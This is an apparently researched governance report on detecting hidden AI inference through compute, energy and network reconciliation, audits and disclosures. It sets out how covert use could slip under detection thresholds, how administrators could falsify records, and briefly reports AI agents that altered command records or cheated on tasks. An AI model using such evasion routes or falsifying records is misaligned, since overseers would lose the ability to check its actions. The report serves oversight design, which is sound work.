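Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) designed four kinds of task in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Hash puzzles need many guesses at once and keep the general-purpose circuits busy. Long chains of squarings, where each step needs the result of the last, test whether the chip can work without interruption. Large matrix multiplications occupy the circuits that AI models use most. The fourth task reads data that should be in the chip's own memory, and takes longer if the data are elsewhere. Each task includes a fresh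 random number so that nobody can compute the answer in advance. The verifier compares the average time over many rounds with a limit.

The check might not need many tasks. With the hidden copy included, the scheduler record would list 2,800 idle hours a day, 400 of them falsely. Twenty tasks sent at random times to chips recorded as idle would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one busy chip. This assumes that a single task is enough to distinguish a busy chip from an idle one, and that the hidden work doesn't pause when the task arrives. Pausing would be less effective against a memory task, because a model's weights stay in memory between requests.

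Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage", not proofs, and don't claim the tasks are secure against a determined operator. The tasks also use power and accelerator time, which the verifier has to count.

### Network taps and memory wiping

Cankaya's system overview describes a design that monitors network cables instead of chips. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a link, cover every link in and out of a group of a few hundred accelerators and send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each stretch contains. Later the verifier picks stretches at random, and computers in a sealed area of the data centre check them against the hashes and rerun the inference. Each side trusts only its own computer, so nothing leaves the area unless the results agree.

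Tapping the network links gives the verifier a record that the operator doesn't write. If engineers used a hidden model, their prompts and its answers would cross a tapped link, and no log entry would match them. But text takes up little space, so few stretches of traffic would contain these messages. If 0.1% did, the verifier would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen stretches for a 95% chance of finding one. Cankaya leaves open whether an operator can explain all of a data centre's outgoing traffic, which includes remote logins and file transfers.

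The taps also miss any data that leaves another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That may be enough to stop large-scale use, but at four bytes per token, one kilobit per second carries about 30 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a small group to hold a conversation.

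*Memory wiping* erases whatever a machine has stored. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it under a tight deadline. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a late answer suggests that the data was kept elsewhere to leave room for something else. Wiping the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours. Anyone running a hidden model would then have to reload its weights over a tapped link.

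The overview also proposes *resource accounting*, in which the verifier simulates how much memory and compute the declared work should use and compares this with the tokens the machines produced. This resembles the accelerator-hour balance, but reruns give better estimates of what each job used.

Much of this is still a design:

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns within a tolerance | TOPLOC tests on three models, and DiFR code for vLLM | Strong evidence against operators who exploit the tolerance |
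| Exact reruns | Cankaya's GPU tests and software emulator | A fast emulator |
| Proofs of inference | FlashProve, an open-source prototype | Longer requests and a lower cost |
| Tasks for idle chips | Measurements on GPUs | A protocol that resists evasion |
| Network taps | Commercial taps | A version that two hostile states would both accept |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments | A demonstration that timing can tell one server's memory from another's |
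| Resource accounting | An outline | Published tests |

A company checking its own staff could do without some of the missing parts. Its security team can read the company's traffic, so it could use ordinary taps, which are already in wide use. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which monitors its exchange network in Frankfurt with 60 commercial devices. The team would have to prevent the cluster's administrators from accessing the taps and their records.

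### True entries and missing entries

The verifier can check only entries in the log, so if the engineers leave out some work but add nothing false, every rerun would match and every proof would be valid.

The taps can reveal missing entries because they provide an independent total to compare with the log, in bytes instead of accelerator-hours. Tasks for idle chips help by correcting the idle term. Reruns and proofs mostly limit how much false work the log can contain. Only the balance can be used to check whether 400 accelerator-hours are missing from an otherwise truthful log.

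## How large a residual would hide a covert campaign

The engineers' 400 accelerator-hours a day add up to 12,000 a month. Even a verifier who knew exactly how many hours were missing would still need to work out what someone could do with them. A significant quantity of inference, like the 8 kg for plutonium, would be the approximate amount above which a verifier can't rule out that someone has carried out a particular harmful project. A single figure for all projects probably wouldn't make sense.

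### Why the quantity depends on the campaign

A verifier can't simply add up tokens from different models, as inspectors can with kilograms of plutonium. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with fairly strong security controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded in the institute's tests. Verifiers therefore have to define a significant quantity for a specific model and task.

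Breaking into a real company would probably cost more than the $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter less in the insider setting, though, because engineers who run their own copy of a model may be able to remove its safeguards too.

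A campaign's token use also includes failed attempts, which figures quoted for a single success leave out. On an easier simulated network, the AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who keeps trying would need about 3.3 attempts on average to succeed, or up to about 330 million tokens.

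It also matters whether the same model is available elsewhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An engineer who wanted to build such attacks could rent a few chips and would have little reason to hide the work in an employer's cluster. Reconciliation is more useful where the operator's own model can do things that public models can't.

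### A scale of campaigns

The comparisons in this section use a fleet of 100,000 accelerators over a 30-day month, or 72 million accelerator-hours. Where only a campaign's cost in dollars is known, dividing it by an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour gives the hours. That price is a round number for illustration, and halving it would double the hours.

For campaigns measured in tokens, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) offers a way to estimate the hours. It models how fast the world's roughly 3.5 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and adjusts the result to match 111 benchmark runs. Dividing its world totals by the number of chips gives these rates:

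| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per day per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written | 5,800 | 500 million |
| 25,000 read, 1,000 written | 1,700 | 150 million |
| 128,000 read, 1,000 written | 145 | 12.5 million |

The rates include time spent reading the prompts. Ordinary questions resemble the top row, and agents working on a large body of code or documents resemble the lower two. The most capable closed models are probably slower, since Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5.

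Suppose one executive or engineer regularly asks a hidden model for advice. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used around 1 million output tokens a day, and that an Apple engineer's daily allowance of $300 buys about 5 million. At 1 million a day, one person would use 30 million tokens a month, which takes about 5 accelerator-hours with medium-length prompts and 58 with the longest ones.

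**A specialist task.** At $3 an hour, the $168 network attack comes to 56 accelerator-hours, less than a millionth of the fleet's month. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much harder project, in which one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. That converts to 33,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.05% of the fleet's month.

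A second project allows a check on that conversion. The same model improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, again for roughly $100,000. It wrote one billion output tokens. At the rates in the table, that should take between 48 and 1,900 accelerator-hours, depending on prompt length, so either the 33,000-hour figure is at least 17 times too high or the model is far slower than Kimi K2.6. Both are plausible. A developer's price includes profit, which Epoch AI guesses is half the price for OpenAI's models, and insiders wouldn't pay it. But a secret copy with few users produces fewer tokens per accelerator-hour than a busy public service. The 33,000 hours are probably a high estimate for this kind of project, so a real campaign would probably be smaller and harder for the verifier to detect.

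**A standing workforce.** In a larger campaign, many agents would work around the clock, for example writing software or watching for opponents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Such an agent works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees combined.

The number of agents a chip can run depends heavily on the model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, in a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, NVIDIA served 57.5 agents at once per GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a relatively cheap model. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware chipmakers could produce from 2025 to 2027 would run about 1.9 billion agents on that model. On the most capable models, the same hardware would match the working hours of 140 million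 to 700 million full-time employees, which is equivalent to roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running around the clock. Each of those agents therefore needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a GB300 could run only about one to five of them. A thousand such agents would occupy 200 to 1,000 chips, or 144,000 to 720,000 accelerator-hours a month.

**Processing data on a whole population.** Suppose a model reads 2,000 tokens of messages a day (about 1,500 words) from each of the 342 million people in the United States and writes 250 tokens of notes on each person. It would read 684 billion tokens a day, slightly more than DeepSeek's public service did on the day described earlier. At the rate in the top row of the rates table, which has the same ratio of reading to writing, the job would take about 4,100 accelerator-hours a day, or 171 chips running around the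 clock. At the H100 rates LMSYS published for DeepSeek's model, it would take about nine times as many hours.

| Campaign | Output tokens | Accelerator-hours | Share of the fleet's month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's consultation for a month | 30 million | 5–58 | Under 0.0001% |
| Attack on the test network | About 2 million | 56 | Under 0.0001% |
| HAWK attack | About 1 billion | 33,000 | 0.05% |
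| 1,000 highly capable agents for a month | Up to 90 billion | 144,000–720,000 | 0.2–1% |
| Messages of 342 million people for a month | 2.6 trillion | 123,000–1.1 million | 0.2–1.6% |

The token counts for the two attacks assume the AES project's cost of $100 per million output tokens. The count for the agents assumes that each runs without pauses at 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users accept. Agents spend some of their time waiting for tools, so the true count would be lower.

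Reading the messages of an entire country could take fewer chips than running 1,000 agents. The reading is simple enough for a small model, which can process short messages in large batches, while the agents need a top model and long contexts. The number of people a campaign affects is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it needs.

### What a balance for the whole fleet would miss

Suppose σ is 1% of the fleet's accelerator-hours, or 720,000 a month. This assumption is favourable, because in the earlier energy balance for the 1,000-accelerator cluster, σ was nearly 5% of the energy with a utility meter and about 2% with server meters and careful calibration. The smallest reliably detectable loss, 3.29σ, is then about 2.4 million accelerator-hours a month, equivalent to running 3,290 chips full-time.

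Every campaign in the table falls below this limit, which would leave room for 71 projects as large as the HAWK attack, or more than 42,000 attacks on the test network. A single HAWK attack raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 5.5%. Even at the high estimate of 1.1 million hours, reading the messages of 342 million people would set off the alarm in slightly less than half of months.

Spending figures support much the same conclusion without relying on the assumed $3. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month. The $100,000 for the HAWK attack is 0.003% of a month's spending. A 1% error in the monthly figure would be $33 million, enough to pay for about 330 such projects.

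Covert use is harder to detect in a larger fleet. In the cluster of 1,000 accelerators, a σ of 1% is 7,200 hours a month, and the engineers' 12,000 hours would set off the alarm about half the time. If they ran the same copy in the fleet of 100,000, the chance would be 5.2%, barely above the false-alarm rate. The largest AI companies, which also have the most capable models, are therefore the hardest to check this way.

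The next table shows what someone could run with the missing hours for each residual. The token figures use Kimi K2.6's rates, and the agent figures are for GB300s.

| Residual | Chips running all month | Output tokens a day, 25,000-token prompts | Output tokens a day, 128,000-token prompts | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 15 billion | 1.25 billion | 5,750 | 100–500 |
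| 1% | 1,000 | 150 billion | 12.5 billion | 57,500 | 1,000–5,000 |
| 6% | 6,000 | 900 billion | 75 billion | 345,000 | 6,000–30,000 |

With ordinary 8,000-token requests, the three residuals would allow 50 billion, 500 billion and 3 trillion output tokens a day.

A residual of only 0.1% would be enough to write as many tokens as the whole AES project every day, even with the longest prompts. At 1%, the daily total with 25,000-token prompts would be about twice what Meta's whole workforce used, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that those employees' requests had the same mix of reading and writing.

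The 6% row represents an audit whose estimate of total accelerator-hours is wrong by 6%. This figure is close to the β of 0.059 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* only by chance. β is a different quantity, a fraction of arithmetic capacity, and its value assumes several checks that nobody can yet carry out.

### One balance for each rack

Racks are natural candidates for smaller balance areas, and many of Nvidia's newest chips come in racks of 72. One rack supplies 51,840 accelerator-hours a month, so if σ is still 1%, the detectable loss is about 1,700 hours. Doing all the work for the HAWK attack in a single rack would take nearly two thirds of that rack's monthly hours, so the verifier would almost certainly detect it.

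But the fleet has 1,389 racks, so if the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each one, about 69 racks will raise false alarms every month. A large company could investigate that many, but staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole fleet at 5%, the verifier would have to raise each rack's alarm threshold from 1.645σ to about 4σ. The detectable loss then rises to 5.6σ, or 2,900 chip-hours, equivalent to about four of the rack's 72 chips running all month.

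Hidden work can also be spread over many racks. The HAWK attack would add only 24 hours to each rack if it were shared equally among all 1,389, which is less than a twentieth of a rack's σ. If it were shared among 100 racks, it would add 333 hours to each and raise the expected number of alarms from 69 to about 80. The number normally varies by about eight from month to month, so 80 alarms wouldn't be especially surprising.

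Adding up the residuals from all the racks might catch work spread this thinly, but only if the racks' errors are independent. Independent errors largely cancel, so the fleet's σ falls to about 19,000 hours and the smallest detectable loss is around 64,000 hours, or 0.09% of the total. If all the errors come from one wrong conversion rate between tokens and hours, the fleet's σ is 720,000 hours again. A real fleet would have some independent error and some shared error. With a shared error of just 0.5%, the smallest detectable loss can't fall below about 1.2 million hours, however many racks there are.

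The verifier can remove a shared error by comparing racks that do the same kind of work. If the conversion rate is wrong, all of them will show a similar residual, and a rack with hidden work will stand out. The comparison works only if some racks have no hidden work. Hidden work spread evenly across the racks raises every residual by the same amount, so the verifier can't distinguish it from a calibration error.

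A large model needs a minimum number of chips whenever it is running, because together they have to hold its weights. Epoch AI gives the weights of Kimi K2.6 as 500 GB at four bits each, and a GB200 has about 186 GB of memory. One copy therefore needs at least three chips, and probably four to leave room for the key-value cache. Four chips are 5.6% of a rack, and the copy occupies them for as long as it runs, even if it uses only a tiny share of the rack's capacity over the month.

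### Short bursts and slow use

A monthly balance dilutes work that lasts a few days. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and used an average of about 556 chips. In a balance covering only those 60 hours, the fleet supplies 6 million accelerator-hours and σ is 60,000. The attack's 33,000 accelerator-hours are then 0.56σ, compared with 0.05σ in the monthly balance, and the chance of an alarm rises from 5.5% to about 14%. But a month contains 12 such periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% each, an honest fleet has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a month.

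Short balances are more useful for single racks. A hidden copy that occupies four chips of one rack for a full day uses 96 of the rack's 1,728 chip-hours, or 5.6σ. Daily balances for every rack come to about 41,700 tests a month, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms. If the verifier raises the threshold until the chance of any false alarm in a month is 5%, it still has about an 80% chance of catching the copy that day.

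This is the best result any of these remedies gives, and it depends almost entirely on σ, the daily error for a rack. If σ is 2% instead of 1%, the chance of detection falls from 80% to about 3%. Errors of 2% or more seem likely, because the mix of requests varies much more from day to day in one rack than from month to month across the whole fleet. Very short tasks would also go undetected. The quickest run against the test network lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9. That is about 17 accelerator-hours, or 1σ of one rack's daily balance.

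Slow use calls for a test that remembers earlier days. Adding up all the residuals since some fixed date works poorly if the hidden use began much later, because months of ordinary noise come before it. A *cumulative sum* test (CUSUM) avoids this by restarting from zero whenever the total drops:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Rₜ/σ − k)

Each day t, the verifier adds the residual Rₜ to a running total S and subtracts an allowance k. Ordinary errors rarely exceed the allowance for long, so S keeps returning to zero. A steady loss pushes S upwards until it passes an alarm level.

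With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, the test gives one false alarm about every 940 days if the daily errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. For the fleet of 100,000, daily σ at 1% is 24,000 hours. A standard approximation gives these average delays:

| Steady hidden use | Size in σ | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1 | 10 days |
| 500 chips | 0.5 | 38 days |
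| 250 chips | 0.25 | 140 days |
| 17 chips (the engineers' copy) | 0.017 | 815 days |

The test does much better than a single monthly balance, raising an alarm in little more than a month for a loss of half the monthly balance's σ. The engineers' copy, though, would take 815 days to trigger an alarm, which is nearly as long as the wait for a false alarm, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of hidden use. In the cluster of 1,000 accelerators, the same copy amounts to 1.7σ a day, and the test would find it in about five days.

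Calibration errors spoil this test too. If the verifier's conversion rate leaves 0.5% of the fleet's hours unexplained every day, the test will raise an alarm after about 38 days even if nobody is hiding anything. The verifier could measure the average residual over a few months and subtract it, but this would also subtract any hidden use already under way in those months. The test could then find only campaigns that start or grow later.

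Changes in legitimate work can also cause false alarms. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. Suppose such agents take 10% of a fleet's hours, the verifier underestimates those hours by a tenth, and the agents' use doubles. The unexplained part grows from 1% of the fleet's hours to 2%, a shift of one σ, which is the same as 1,000 chips of hidden use. To avoid such alarms, the company would have to recalibrate often, preferably on machines that the verifier controls, so that hidden work doesn't inflate the new rates.

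### Why a fixed percentage hides more each year

If a company kept its residual at 1% for several years, the missing hours would become much more useful over that time, even though the company might regard its performance as steady. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run agents far more efficiently than you would expect from their arithmetic speed.

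If the fleet of 100,000 GB300s grew at the same rate, the number of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents that a 1% residual could hide would rise from 57,500 to about 265,000 after one year and 1.2 million after two. To keep the number at 57,500, the verifier would have to cut the residual to 0.22% after one year and 0.05% after two. None of the methods for measuring energy or predicting token rates has improved nearly that fast.

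A limit stated in accelerator-hours would also become outdated as chips improve. Wccftech gives 1.4 agents per chip for Nvidia's H200, compared with 57.5 for the GB300. The engineers' 17 chips would run about 23 agents if they were H200s and about 960 if they were GB300s, but the accelerator-hours in the balance would be the same.

The price of a given level of AI ability is also falling, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that it is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate held for cryptographic research, a project that cost $100,000 in 2026 would cost about $7,700 in 2027 and $590 in 2028. At a constant $3 per accelerator-hour, the compute it needs would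 fall from 33,000 hours to 2,600 and then to about 200. Over those two years, the number of such projects that fit below the fleet's detection limit would rise from 71 to about 12,000.

That last number is speculative. Prices on benchmarks may fall faster than the cost of open-ended research, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so the hours would shrink less than the dollars. Multiplying the 13-fold figure by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would count the gains from better chips twice, because both figures include them.

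There is still a reasonable case for a percentage limit, because success in some campaigns depends on how much AI the other side has. Defenders get cheaper models too, and Anthropic expects the designers of cryptographic schemes to use them to strengthen their standards. If defences improve as quickly as attacks, breaking into a well-run network might keep taking a similar share of the world's computing power, so a fixed percentage would be a sensible limit.

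But this doesn't apply to campaigns whose targets stay the same size. The United States will have about as many people next year, and they will write about as many messages. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. If a fleet's capacity grew at that rate, the share needed to read all those messages would fall from 0.17% to 0.05% in one year and 0.015% in two.

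## Who keeps the records and what follows a discrepancy

Reconciliation works only if the records disagree when somebody hides work. An administrator who can edit the inference log, the scheduler record and the stored meter readings can make them agree whatever the machines did. To hide the engineers' 400 accelerator-hours, the administrator could add a fake training job of that size to the scheduler record, which would also explain the energy. Or the administrator could list the hours as idle and lower the meter readings by 200 kWh, the energy the hidden copy used above the normal idle level. Either change would remove the discrepancy, and more accurate meters would not prevent this.

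Companies have the same problem with money, and many deal with it by having one person approve payments and another keep the books. In a computing cluster, the team running the jobs would not be able to change the stored power readings, and the team keeping the readings would not be able to change the job records. The engineers would then need help from someone on each team.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of AI agent, provided that the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't find out in advance what the auditor will check. If agents can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from reducing what they gain or making concealment harder. Audits of people can't be quite as rare, because nobody can lose more than they have, but they also depend on the evidence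 surviving. Gans and Holden also cite an investigation of agents that learned to make a record of computer commands show different actions from the ones they took. A company should therefore allow for the possibility that its own agents will alter its records.

A copy held elsewhere protects a record only against changes made after it was copied. If the cluster's administrators control the software that reads a chip's sensors, they can falsify a reading before anyone copies it. At least one record therefore has to come from equipment the administrators don't run.

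### Copies beyond the operator's reach

The table lists who could hold an independent copy of each record in the insider, company and treaty settings.

| Record | Insiders hiding from their company | Company hiding from an auditor | State hiding from another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Finance department and supplier | Chip maker or cloud provider | Exporting country, with inspectors to count the chips |
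| Utility bills | Utility and finance department | Utility, with copies to the auditor | Utility, if the state doesn't control it |
| Power meters | Facilities staff with no accounts on the cluster | Auditor, using sealed meters | Each side, using its own meters |
| Scheduler record | Security team, through a live copy | Auditor or cloud provider | Operator keeps it, verifier holds hashes |
| Inference log | Security team, through a live copy | Auditor, with customers' bills as a cross-check | Operator keeps it, verifier holds hashes |

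Purchase records set the total number of accelerator-hours, so nothing below them in the table can reveal a chip they omit. When chips are rented, an outside firm already has a copy of these records. OpenAI, for example, describes in a job advertisement how it turns capacity from cloud companies, data-centre landlords and other operators into computing for its models. The problem is much harder between states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compliance between rival countries, does not cover chip tracking and acknowledges that a government could defeat the system by secretly building a data centre with a domestic company.

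A utility bill is almost impossible for an insider to alter, but it reveals only large forgeries. In the earlier energy balance for one site, the errors in the utility meter and the building's overhead combine to about 210 kWh a day, so an administrator who lowered the server readings by 200 kWh a day would stay within that error. Facilities staff therefore need to keep the server readings too.

The draft design divides custody of the scheduler record and the log in the same way as Cankaya's network taps. The data stays at the operator's site, and only hashes go to the verifier. The verifier can also re-examine old records with newer software, so anyone cheating would have to anticipate checks that don't exist yet. For this to work, the operator has to store the data for as long as the agreement requires.

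### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed recent proposal for outside checks is *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It suggests that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. Its aim is to deliberately slow AI development, which Lifland calls pacing, rather than to find secret inference. But the auditors would have to check both that the computing they can see matches the company's claims and that there is no computing that they can't see. Reconciling compute and energy use with inference logs addresses the second question. Lifland reports "medium" confidence in the argument.

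A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could do this. It would first build a database covering all its accelerator-hours. Every entry would give the hours, the type of chip and the time window, with further fields for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further fields |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
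| Inference for customers | Account key, model, tokens, transcript, and whether the data feed into training |
| Internal inference | The same fields, with links to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

Dean and Larsen count reinforcement-learning rollouts and evaluations as internal inference, so the database would record tokens for research work that ordinary inference logs often omit. The links between jobs would also help when agents start other agents, as in the Anthropic incident with the deleted jobs.

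AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the work by whether it makes the company's models more capable. In the example disclosure, such "capabilities" research takes 64% of the computing. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% goes to customer traffic that feeds back into training. Misuse safeguards and other research take 4% each, and the remaining 7% is idle.

Idle capacity here means spare machines, downtime and new racks that nobody has started using. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 7% is about 5 million accelerator-hours a month. If the company reported 7% idle but the true figure were 6%, it could hide 720,000 accelerator-hours a month, enough for more than 20 projects the size of the HAWK attack. An auditor who accepted 7% as plausible without evidence for each chip would miss this.

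About every two weeks, the company would publish its allocation, along with its methods, the ratios it uses to compare different chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their computing. The 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project if a tenth of the hours in that category were mislabelled, and a 26% chance if a hundredth were. Readers would still have to recognise that the project's description was misleading.

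An outside audit matters because published claims are often hard to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with the claims.

### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic process is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They list seven attacks, and two of those that worry them most don't require an outright lie. A company could move work to computers outside the company, or classify capabilities research as something else. They also mention dishonest executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

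Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. Calculating this figure means adding errors differently than for σ. Three independent accidental errors of 2% combine to about 3.5%, but an operator who exploits three loopholes of 2% each gains the full 6%. Nobody has yet carried out such an audit, and in the blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

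If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, it would be tolerable for pacing. A company with a 20% limit on capabilities research might be using 26%, which is almost a third over the limit but still far below the 66% in the example without pacing. For hidden inference, 6% is very large. In the fleet of 100,000 accelerators, it is 4.3 million accelerator-hours a month, enough for about 130 HAWK attacks or for running about 350 copies like the engineers' secret one.

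The disclosures might still help against insiders indirectly. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards who have to sign such reports would check their own companies more carefully to avoid publishing something false. A board could ask for much smaller errors than an outside auditor can achieve, since it can order any measurement.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who favours slowing AI development, would rather block companies from using their newest models internally than limit research computing. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge limits on research computing to be about as good as delays on internal use, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The disagreement matters less for record-keeping than it seems because, as Lifland points out, a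 ban on using a model internally also requires someone to check that no unmonitored chips are running it, which is what the engineers in the example are doing.

Verification may also be able to rely more on people than on meters. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally could be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties. The project would still prefer auditors with access like that of privileged employees. Whistleblowers are probably a good defence against a company-wide deception, which needs many participants, but a poor one against a scheme known only to the three or four engineers running it.

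### Investigating an unexplained residual

Suppose the company with 1,000 accelerators finds a residual of 400 accelerator-hours for one day. If σ is 1% of the total, or 240 hours, this is just above the alarm level of 395 hours. There is no agreed procedure for the next steps, but their order matters because some of them warn whoever is hiding the work.

1. **Preserve the records.** The investigators copy the job records, activity counters and network data before they ask anyone about them. The monitoring software may soon overwrite detailed readings. The investigators shouldn't include the cluster's own administrators.
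2. **Recheck the measurements.** If staff removed two eight-chip servers for repair but left them in the inventory, the error would be 384 hours, nearly the whole residual. Records that begin the day at different times could also cause a gap.
3. **Balance each server separately.** The cluster has 125 servers, each supplying 192 accelerator-hours a day. A wrong conversion rate would spread the residual widely, leaving about 3 hours on each server. A secret copy on three servers would leave about 133 hours on each of them.
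4. **Interview the job owners.** The investigators speak separately to everyone who had jobs on the suspicious servers and ask for what the jobs produced, such as test results, saved weights or scored answers.
5. **Rerun samples.** They draw logged work from those servers in proportion to the hours it claims and repeat it on trusted hardware.
6. **Escalate.** If the hours are still unexplained, the case goes to someone who doesn't report to the people running the cluster, such as a board committee or an outside auditor.

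Investigators need to be free to leave a case unresolved, or they will be tempted to close the gap with an unsupported adjustment, such as a larger entry for crashed jobs. Any correction should come with evidence that someone other than the job's owner can check. A discrepancy on one day proves little, but repeated discrepancies on the same servers would be hard to attribute to chance. This is a good reason to publish unresolved discrepancies, as Dean and Larsen recommend, and to keep a running list of them inside the company.

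Most alarms will be false if hidden use is rare. With an alarm level of 1.645σ, a secret copy that uses 400 hours a day triggers an alarm about half the time. If such use occurs on one day in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 will be real. The early steps need to be quick and easy enough to repeat for every alarm, and investigators should treat the people they interview as probably innocent.

Using AI to read the job records and transcripts would speed up an investigation but add its own false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of the cases where agents cheated on their tasks, but at scale produced about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Those auditors looked for misbehaviour in complete transcripts, so the rates may differ for an investigator looking for work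 missing from the logs.

In a treaty, a false accusation could end the agreement. A hash mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that excusing every mismatch as a malfunction will let a cheat pass off violations as faults, while treating every mismatch as a violation will make the agreement collapse. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common and agreeing on a normal fault rate. If mismatches exceeded that rate, the parties would go through fixed stages of disclosure until they could attribute the problem to error or malice. The draft leaves open what an investigation at the last stage would involve, which is partly a political question.

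### Customers' privacy, trade secrets and cost

Most of the investigation doesn't require anyone to read a conversation, because the balance uses hours, token counts and job identifiers. Only the reruns need prompts and answers, which can stay in a sealed area of the operator's building.

Traffic under *zero data retention* contracts, where the provider doesn't keep customers' prompts or answers, is harder to verify. The database that Dean and Larsen propose would still record its tokens and hours, but without a transcript, a verifier couldn't recount the tokens or rerun the request. An operator could therefore hide work by labelling it as zero-retention traffic. In their example disclosure, customer traffic takes 21% of the company's computing. If a third of that traffic came under such contracts, 7% of the company's computing would be impossible to rerun, which equals the idle share.

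Bills offer a partial solution. Customers know roughly how much they used and paid, so an auditor could ask a random sample of them to confirm their totals, much as financial auditors ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe. The provider could also rerun a few requests before deleting them and keep only the result of the comparison. Neither check requires customers to reveal what they asked the model. But internal inference can carry the same label in the proposed database, and it has no outside customer to confirm the bill. A company worried about its own staff should probably ban unlogged internal transcripts or require a second team to approve each exception.

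Trade secrets limit how much an outsider can see. Job records reveal what a company is researching, and its code and datasets are among its most valuable property. A percentage reported every two weeks reveals much less, though competitors would still learn how a company divides its computing between research and customers. Auditors of a company can read sensitive records on its premises and take away only their conclusions. Rival states would not trust each other's auditors with that much access, so verification between them would rely on hashes and sealed facilities.

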